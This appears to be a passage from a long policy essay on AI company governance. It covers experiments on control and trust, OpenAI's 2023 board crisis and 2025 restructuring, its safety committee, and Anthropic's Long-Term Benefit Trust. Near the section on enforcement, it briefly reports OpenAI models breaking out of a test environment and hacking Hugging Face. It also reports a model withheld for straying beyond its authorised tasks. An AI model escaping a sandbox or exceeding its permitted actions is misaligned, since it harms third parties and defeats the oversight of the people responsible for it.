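The calculation so far leaves out any loss of goodwill. Hassabis thinks that bargaining over binding terms uses goodwill up. Some experimental evidence supports him, though much of it comes from situations rather unlike his.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran the best-known experiment in 2006. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could either impose a minimum or leave the agent free. A minimum guaranteed something from selfish agents, who would otherwise give nothing, but low minimums reduced the average amount given. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave an average of 25 if left free and 12 if controlled. When it was 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. When it was 20, they were nearly the same. Weak control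 was the worst choice because it offended people without making them give much.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues later repeated the experiment four times. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but usually found the costs too small to cancel its benefits. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe the results from laboratories in different countries as mixed, and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people react to control.

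The effect does appear outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control?*, hired 693 American workers through Amazon's online job market to extract information from pictures of lacrosse matches. The workers, who didn't know they were in a study, first did 20 pictures for a flat payment of one dollar. For the next 20, the researchers told a randomly chosen group that they would not be paid if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. Output in that group was 5.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. Among workers who had put in more time when nobody was checking, it was 8.7% lower, and 20.5% lower on the hardest third of the pictures.

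The controlled workers marked fewer readable pictures as unreadable, which the employer was checking, but they made 16.8% more errors in the pictures they transcribed. A manager who looked only at the controlled measure would have thought the policy had worked. This matters for AI companies that depend on motivated people doing difficult work. But Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a control that workers could easily get around, to isolate the harmful effects of control. They also warn that their results may not apply to people who join an organisation where the controls already exist.

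In a 2002 study by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, participants played a four-round game in which each had to decide whether to trust a partner. Trust fell sharply once the researchers withdrew a binding contract, as Magee (2003) explains in *Doing Away with Lawyers*. While the contract was in force, people couldn't tell whether a partner was cooperating out of goodwill or because the contract required it. When promises were non-binding, they could attribute the cooperation to goodwill. Malhotra advised nonprofit managers to avoid very detailed contracts, which take away their ability "to go out of their way to cooperate".

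Other researchers have found the same drop in trust, but with limits. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara) reports that trust falls after people lose formal enforcement, but that reputation systems do not have this effect. Robbins (2016) finds that the effect of constraints depends on why people think others behave well, and that constraints greatly increase trust among those who already attribute good behaviour to outside pressure. Many outsiders probably see AI companies' good behaviour that way, so a binding structure might raise their trust even if it irritated the executives it bound.

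In Malhotra and Murnighan's study, participants lost trust when their contracts ended. People often cite this result as a reason to avoid contracts, but it is at least as much a reason not to withdraw them. A company that adopts a firm rule and later abandons it may end up less trusted than if it had never adopted one. That risk doesn't arise while the rule stays in place, because nobody has to rely on goodwill alone.

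Contracts and trust between companies mostly support each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers and concluded that a contract can be a foundation for trust, according to WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. The largest collection of evidence is *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (2015), in which Cao and Lumineau combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. They found that contracts, trust and shared norms tended to go together, and that the combination improved satisfaction and performance and reduced opportunism. The strength of the link varied with the type and length of the relationship, the institutions around it and how researchers measured contracts.

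These studies are mostly surveys, so they can't show that contracts produce trust. Companies that already trust each other may find it easier to agree on a detailed contract. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a continuing debate in which some scholars hold that contracts crowd out motives based on trust. Still, if binding terms regularly damaged business relationships, it would be odd to find the opposite pattern across 149 studies.

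Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that people judge their later treatment against the contract they signed, and see its terms as fair if they agreed to them while they still had other options. If the contract lets one side decide later, when the other can no longer leave, the other may resent the decision and quietly do a worse job.

Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested this with students playing buyers and sellers. A buyer could offer either a fixed price or a range from which to choose the price later, and two sellers competed for the contract. The fixed price, or the bottom of the range, settled near 10. The seller's cost was usually 10 but occasionally 16, so a buyer who had fixed the price lost the trade whenever the cost was high. After a trade, the seller could pay a small amount to inflict a large loss on the buyer. If everyone were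 purely rational, buyers would always have chosen the range, because sellers would never have paid to punish them.

When the cost was low, sellers often punished buyers who could choose a price from a range, even though those buyers paid more than the minimum. Sellers rarely punished anyone under a fixed price, though that price left them almost no profit. Fixed prices earned buyers more on average, despite the lost trades. The trade-off remained in later versions that let buyers explain their plans or renegotiate. But in a somewhat different experiment, Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness found that flexible contracts did better when people could talk freely after circumstances had changed.

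DeepMind's founders did most of their bargaining after the sale, when neither side could easily find another partner. According to Hart and Moore's theory, demands cause the most resentment at that stage, so the bad feeling Hassabis remembers may have come more from the timing of the negotiations than from the idea of binding terms. Founders who settle the terms before taking an investor's money should face less resentment.

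### What helps a constitution last

National constitutions are much older attempts to bind people who will hold power later. For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 of them, written since 1789. The typical one lasted about 19 years. The American constitution has lasted far longer, but many others did not outlive the government that wrote them.

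Wars, coups and other crises ended many of these constitutions, but design also made a difference. Constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups had a part in making and upholding them, and if they were more detailed. The finding on amendment makes sense, because people who can't amend an outdated text must live with it or discard it.

The finding on detail is more surprising, because one would expect detailed provisions to go out of date sooner. Elkins and his co-authors suggest that groups which bargain over details learn more about each other, have more invested in the result and leave less to fight about later. Detailed rules also seem to need a way to amend them, since someone has to correct the provisions that turn out wrong. This partly answers Hassabis's complaint about bright lines, because drafters who know that some lines will end up in the wrong place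 can agree at the start on how to move them.

A constitution can last without being obeyed, though, and a dictator may keep one for decades because it never constrains the regime. Political stability might also explain both why some constitutions are amended and why they last, since stable countries may find it easier to pass amendments.

It also matters who can amend the rules. Most national constitutions require more than an ordinary vote, such as a two-thirds majority, a second vote after an election or a referendum, so a government usually can't remove an inconvenient provision alone. A company that revises its own safety policy, as Anthropic has, may need no agreement beyond its own board's. The policy would be more like a constitution if management could propose changes but only an outside trustee could approve them, perhaps after a waiting period. Pressure to launch a product is often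 strongest for a few weeks, so a change that takes three months would come too late for an imminent launch.

### Where the comparison with AI companies breaks down

A central bank makes similar decisions again and again, so it can earn a reputation for keeping to its rule. Statisticians measure inflation every month, so the public soon notices if the bank stops. An AI company's most important rule, by contrast, might force a pause only once in ten years, or never. People may not learn whether the company will obey it until after the decision that mattered. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a rule worked, because they would see much the same thing whether or not a pause had prevented a disaster.

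The experiments on control also differ from AI companies in who holds the power. Falk and Kosfeld's agents and the online workers could only put up with the control or do less for the person who imposed it. A board or trust at an AI company is meant to restrain the people at the top, who can also get rid of the restraint. This makes their resentment more dangerous than a worker's, but it is a poor reason to leave them unrestrained, because the executives who would most resent a veto may be the ones who most need it.

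Competition is an even bigger difference. A central bank that refuses to print money doesn't lose control of the country's currency to a rival, but if a laboratory pauses, another may release an equally dangerous model. In the worked example, suppose that half the time a rival would cause the same harm anyway. The rule's expected loss then rises from 8.4 to 15.4 and the insider's from 20*b* to 10 + 10*b*, so the rule is the better choice only if *b* exceeds 0.54. Both arrangements prevent less harm than before, and a board or an executive can do little about that from inside one company. Changing it would take an agreement among the laboratories or a law.

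## Did OpenAI's nonprofit board control the company?

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board, charged with protecting the company's mission, legal control of the company before any large investor arrived. DeepMind's founders never managed to do this. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. No court overturned the decision and no shareholder outvoted the directors, yet within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were off the board.

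### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors, so no investor could remove them. In 2018 they published a charter that committed OpenAI to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also promised in the charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

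Research soon cost more than donors would give. Caputo (2024) recounts in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI moved to a "capped profit" structure in 2019 to attract capital. The nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary and kept control of it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was a safeguard against a few investors owning most of the wealth that AGI might create. It did little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition, since someone who invested $1 billion could make $100 billion before reaching it.

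Microsoft became OpenAI's largest backer. It has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*, but had no board seat in 2023. OpenAI's directors were therefore much more secure than DeepMind's proposed board would have been, because Alphabet could have abolished it. But the company they controlled depended on Microsoft's money and computers, and on several hundred employees who could resign.

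### Five days in November 2023

Three directors had left during 2023 and nobody had replaced them. Of the six who remained, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

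On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Microsoft about their decision only minutes before they told the public.

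Executives spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter calling on the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* reports that about 700 of the 770 employees, or 91%, made this threat. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

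Late on Tuesday the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. In return for his reinstatement, Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible because they could move within days to a company that already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. DeepMind's staff would have needed billions of dollars from outside investors to leave Google. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued it at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman,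 for the money, or because their colleagues had.

The four directors could legally have stayed, keeping the company's name, its contracts and perhaps 70 employees. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position was coherent for a charity that feared its own product, but closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work. Microsoft was willing to hire everyone, so the work would have continued there under an ordinary board elected by shareholders.

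### Why the directors acted

The directors' fuller reasons came out slowly. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever, testifying under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors about Altman's conduct. Much of the memo's evidence had come from Murati.

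When Musk's case reached trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Toner said in a deposition that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reported. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Assuming that the allegation was true, Musk's expert witness on nonprofit law said that no board could accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reported.

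The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, gave a different account of Altman's removal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

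The two accounts overlap, because part-time directors can't inspect a model themselves, and a chief executive who misleads them about safety reviews weakens their ability to act on safety. But the directors were not trying to halt a particular release in November 2023, so the episode is poor evidence about whether a board can delay a product, though it is good evidence about whether one can dismiss a popular chief executive.

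### The clause about AGI

Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff without breaking any agreement. Only one contract term was meant to deny Microsoft access to OpenAI's most powerful technology. It concerned AGI, and the two companies have had to redefine it more than once.

In its early form, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let the nonprofit's board decide when OpenAI had built AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence would not cover that system. The board could thus have denied OpenAI's largest investor a licence to a system by deciding that it was AGI, though nobody knew how to measure whether a system met the definition.

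Microsoft had obvious reasons to want a firmer definition of AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to verify, but it has little to do with danger, since a system might be able to do great harm long before it earned that much.

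The companies changed the term again in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, if that came sooner. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity. The companies renegotiated again in the first half of 2026, which allowed OpenAI to make deals with Amazon and Google.

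This history supports Hassabis's complaint about bright lines. The definition of AGI was too vague to use, and the need for a usable one became more urgent as the technology improved. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The parties repaired the term, as Hart's early models would predict, but they did so for their mutual benefit. The original clause had barred a commercial partner from using AGI. By October 2025 Microsoft had a right to use it for years, and the nonprofit's directors had lost the power to decide alone when AGI had been reached.

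### The bargain of October 2025

That revision was part of a larger reorganisation. OpenAI wanted to raise far more money, and in 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Because the nonprofit was a charity, the change was subject to state oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in OpenAI's case "all of humanity", and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in that state. After they intervened, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

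The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The caps on investors' returns were removed, and the Foundation received shares instead. It now holds $167 billion, which makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation got money much sooner this way, but it gave up a claim to nearly all returns above the caps, which would be worth far more if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI's founders expected.

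Both attorneys general set conditions. The most detailed are in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office. Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create other shares that can vote for directors.

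On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who only have to balance its mission against those interests. The rule also leaves a gap, as economists would expect, because someone has to decide what counts as a matter of safety and security.

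The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety policy. This resembles the last row of the worked example in the previous section, where a rule sets the minimum and a person may add pauses. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director.

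| Power | Who holds it | How it could end | Known use by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Foundation's board | The board gives up its Class N shares | Appointments, but no removal |
| Stop a model's release | Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation changes the committee's authority, after telling California | Two formal requests for delay |
| Block a change to the company's mission | Foundation's board | The board consents, after 21 days' notice to California | None |
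| Take disputes over the terms to court | California's attorney general | Both sides agree in writing to end the memorandum | None |

Nearly all of these powers depend on the Foundation's board, and almost all of its members also sit on the company's board. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only exception. The memorandum required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board within twelve months, and on 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. As the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* notes, two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit only on the nonprofit's board.

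Directors have to put the mission first in both roles, so in principle the overlap should matter little for safety. It may even help, because people on the company's board know what the company is doing. But to remove the company's directors, the Foundation would need several of them to vote for their own removal. Some also have business interests to protect. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner, and Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board. That is too simple, since the board includes D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, but the three directors who voted with D'Angelo left and have not come back.

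### Who can enforce the terms, and has anyone?

Musk went to court to enforce OpenAI's original purpose before the new terms existed. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to Ruwitch (2026), he asked the court to remove both men from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company, and the nonprofit could have received up to $150 billion.

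On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026) and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Fortune, 2026). The jurors ruled only on the time limit, not on Musk's accusations, which is why he called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026).

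The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it exposed a weakness in relying on donors to enforce one. A company usually drifts from its mission gradually, so by the time the drift is unmistakable, it may be too late for a donor to sue.

The 2025 terms have enforcers who are better placed to act. California can take a dispute over the terms to the San Francisco Superior Court, and Delaware's attorney general can act for the charity's beneficiaries. The memorandum gives employees and members of the public no such right. The Foundation could presumably sue the company as a shareholder, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

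California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. The laws cited at the top of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and the state could have used them against a company with no nonprofit parent.

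Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings and timely information that OpenAI promised Bonta in 2025 have not worked as intended.

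### What the safety committee has done

Fortune (2024) reported that the committee took its present form in September 2024, when Altman left it and it gained the authority to delay launches. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said its remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's trial. He said it had formally requested a delay twice, had held up other models by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, counts this as compliance with the 2025 terms.

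Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost. Management's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

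The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack followed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

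All of this happened before any release, so the committee's best-known power was of no use. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it can use that authority only if it knows what is going on. Two years earlier, Caputo had noted that the board depended for its information on safety groups whose members the chief executive appointed. He proposed that the board ratify those appointments and protect the members from dismissal.

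The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum obliges the company to supply staff and resources free of charge, and if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore have insisted on staff for the committee, but its chairman, Taylor, may not have seen the need. He testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

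A more recent decision to hold back a model appears to have come from management. In late September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, announced the decision. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Neither account mentions the committee. Executives may have acted partly because they knew the committee could stop them, but nothing public shows that.

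### A stock market listing

The Foundation has yet to exercise its control over a publicly traded OpenAI. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, when investors had last valued it at $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment" to list and had postponed the listing to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 4 November, Brockman said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

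Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N shares would let the Foundation keep choosing the company's directors even if it sold its whole 26% stake. Without that stake, the Foundation would have no financial reason to favour a risky launch. But investors would be buying into a company whose directors they could never vote out, and those directors must ignore investors' interests when making safety decisions. Investors may pay less for such shares or ask for changes first.

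If OpenAI has trouble listing its shares at a reasonable price, it may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper with Reiter, told Gioino that this would not surprise him. Such a request would be the most severe test of the terms so far, because to keep them the attorneys general would have to refuse a company that brings California a lot of tax revenue.

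### Was the structure bound to fail?

Fried and Reiter think the conflict is "hard-wired" into OpenAI. The company raises billions from investors who want a profit, but directors those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter argue that such directors can do too much as well as too little, and that the 2023 board nearly wiped out the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whom Caputo quotes, was also sceptical that such structures could restrain the profit motive.

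On this reading, investors, executives and employees with shares all pressured the board in 2023 because they stood to lose if it prevailed. Better directors would have faced the same pressure, because those groups would have had the same interests.

Others blame the way the board fired Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. They also relied on evidence from Sutskever and Murati without making sure that either would continue to support them. They never gave staff a specific reason for the firing, so employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without an explanation of the accusation against him.

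Preparation would have helped, though it is hard to say how much. The directors could have published two or three documented examples of the conduct they objected to, had a respected successor ready and spoken to Microsoft first. Some employees would then surely have hesitated to sign the letter threatening to quit. But Microsoft would still have wanted to keep OpenAI's staff working, and warning it might have alerted Altman before the vote. If the board could prevail only by making no mistakes, its control was weak despite its full legal powers.

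Events in 2025 are the stronger evidence that the structure was not bound to fail. The nonprofit kept its legal control after the directors who had tried to use it left, and OpenAI could not remove that control without scrutiny from two attorneys general. An ordinary company could have reorganised with the consent of its directors and shareholders, but OpenAI had to keep the nonprofit in charge, accept a duty to consider only the mission on safety questions, and let a committee keep its power over releases.

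Charity law and officials whom OpenAI could not dismiss deserve most of the credit, since the board itself had agreed to the original plan. Hassabis's prediction that a board would fail "when it came to the crunch" was right about OpenAI's directors in 2023 but less accurate about the nonprofit structure, which still gave outsiders something to enforce two years later.

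## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Anthropic's trustees have a narrower job than the nonprofit directors who dismissed Altman, because they choose only some of the people who govern the company rather than governing it themselves. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and one of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of OpenAI's charter. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

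Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, a company spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But the trust elects directors, and directors can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said she could imagine a repeat of Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. How likely that is depends on how many directors the trust can choose without anyone's permission, and on who can abolish the trust.

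### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, a committee, into the documents for its first investment round in 2021. Investors therefore knew about it when they invested, which should have limited their resentment if Hart and Moore are right about timing. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the two years to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan.

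In the final version, the trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that only the trust holds. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, set out the timetable they had helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. In September 2026, a reverse split merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one without changing its voting rights.

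Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect a customer's confidential data.

The Trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Someone must still be able to sue if the trustees neglect that aim. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic can, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. The public cannot, so only the company the Trust supervises and those stockholders can enforce it.

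The trust has had trouble keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, complained in 2024 that nobody had replaced two of the five original trustees after they left. One of the two was Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. More recent trustees have included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

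In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's filing for its stock market listing, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair description of its members, but perhaps less damaging than it sounds, because trustees choose directors and do not judge models. People who have run large institutions may be good at choosing directors, but they would be less able to notice that a director had badly misjudged a model's dangers.

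### A majority that lasted a month

Under Anthropic's charter, the trust was to gain its full rights by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company raised money quickly, so the date seems to have fallen in November 2024. But directors appointed by the trust did not form a majority of the board until April 2026, about 17 months later.

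The trust's directors soon lost their majority, when Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors in the trust's seats: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter let Anthropic's chief executive break a tie, so management would have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

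The trustees could presumably have filled the seat quickly if they had expected such a vote. They may also have had trouble finding someone, since a suitable director has to understand the industry without working for a competitor or major customer. Still, Anthropic was rewriting its voting rules for the stock market during these months, when a guardian would normally want all its votes.

### The seats after the listing

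Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and listed its shares in November. It expected to sell about $65 billion in shares at a market value above $1.4 trillion, according to *Corporate experiment*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next. At that value, it would be worth about 30 times as much as the next largest listed public benefit corporation.

Accounts of the trust's seats disagree. Just before the listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, gave the trust four of the seven. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board. The word "generally" is important. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report on the filing, explains how the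 seats now work:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

The trust can therefore fill three seats alone and nominate someone for a fourth. Four seats are a majority on the seven-member board, so the fourth decides a close vote.

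The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board gave the founders a legal way to limit that power, through their control of the nominating committee. Under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, a company is "controlled" if one holder can elect most of its board, as the trust can at Anthropic, and controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

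Only the trust can nominate candidates, so the committee can reject them but cannot install its own. While the two disagree, the seat stays empty and the board can split three to three. If the chief executive had a casting vote, as in the earlier charter, a tie would favour management. Once the trust and the committee agree on someone, neither can easily remove that person without the other, so the seventh director could be the most independent member of the board.

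Jesse Fried told the Times that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed. He may be right about ordinary years, when directors rarely split. But in a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model, losing sole control of the deciding seat would weaken the trust considerably. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust might be unable to remove a majority of directors if it disagreed with them.

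Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic could materially reduce the trust's rights only with the consent of the trustees or a large enough supermajority of stockholders. The trustees may have agreed to the change, giving up their clearest power just before the company came under pressure from public investors. If they did not agree, stockholders had already overridden them by then.

### The founders' share

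The founders' new power comes from another single share, Class F. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders keep their 50.1% even if the company issues more shares or they sell their own.

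Without this share, the founders would have had little say. Each of the seven owned between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that such modest stakes would have given them a limited voice once public shareholders arrived. Anthropic argues in the filing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

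Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven decide how it uses its share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Musk alone dominates. This matters for safety because Amodei cannot outvote his colleagues, and four of them could replace the directors whom shareholders elect. But the founders are old colleagues, two of them siblings, who left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. Glenn Davis, who runs a group representing pension funds and other large investors, said that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

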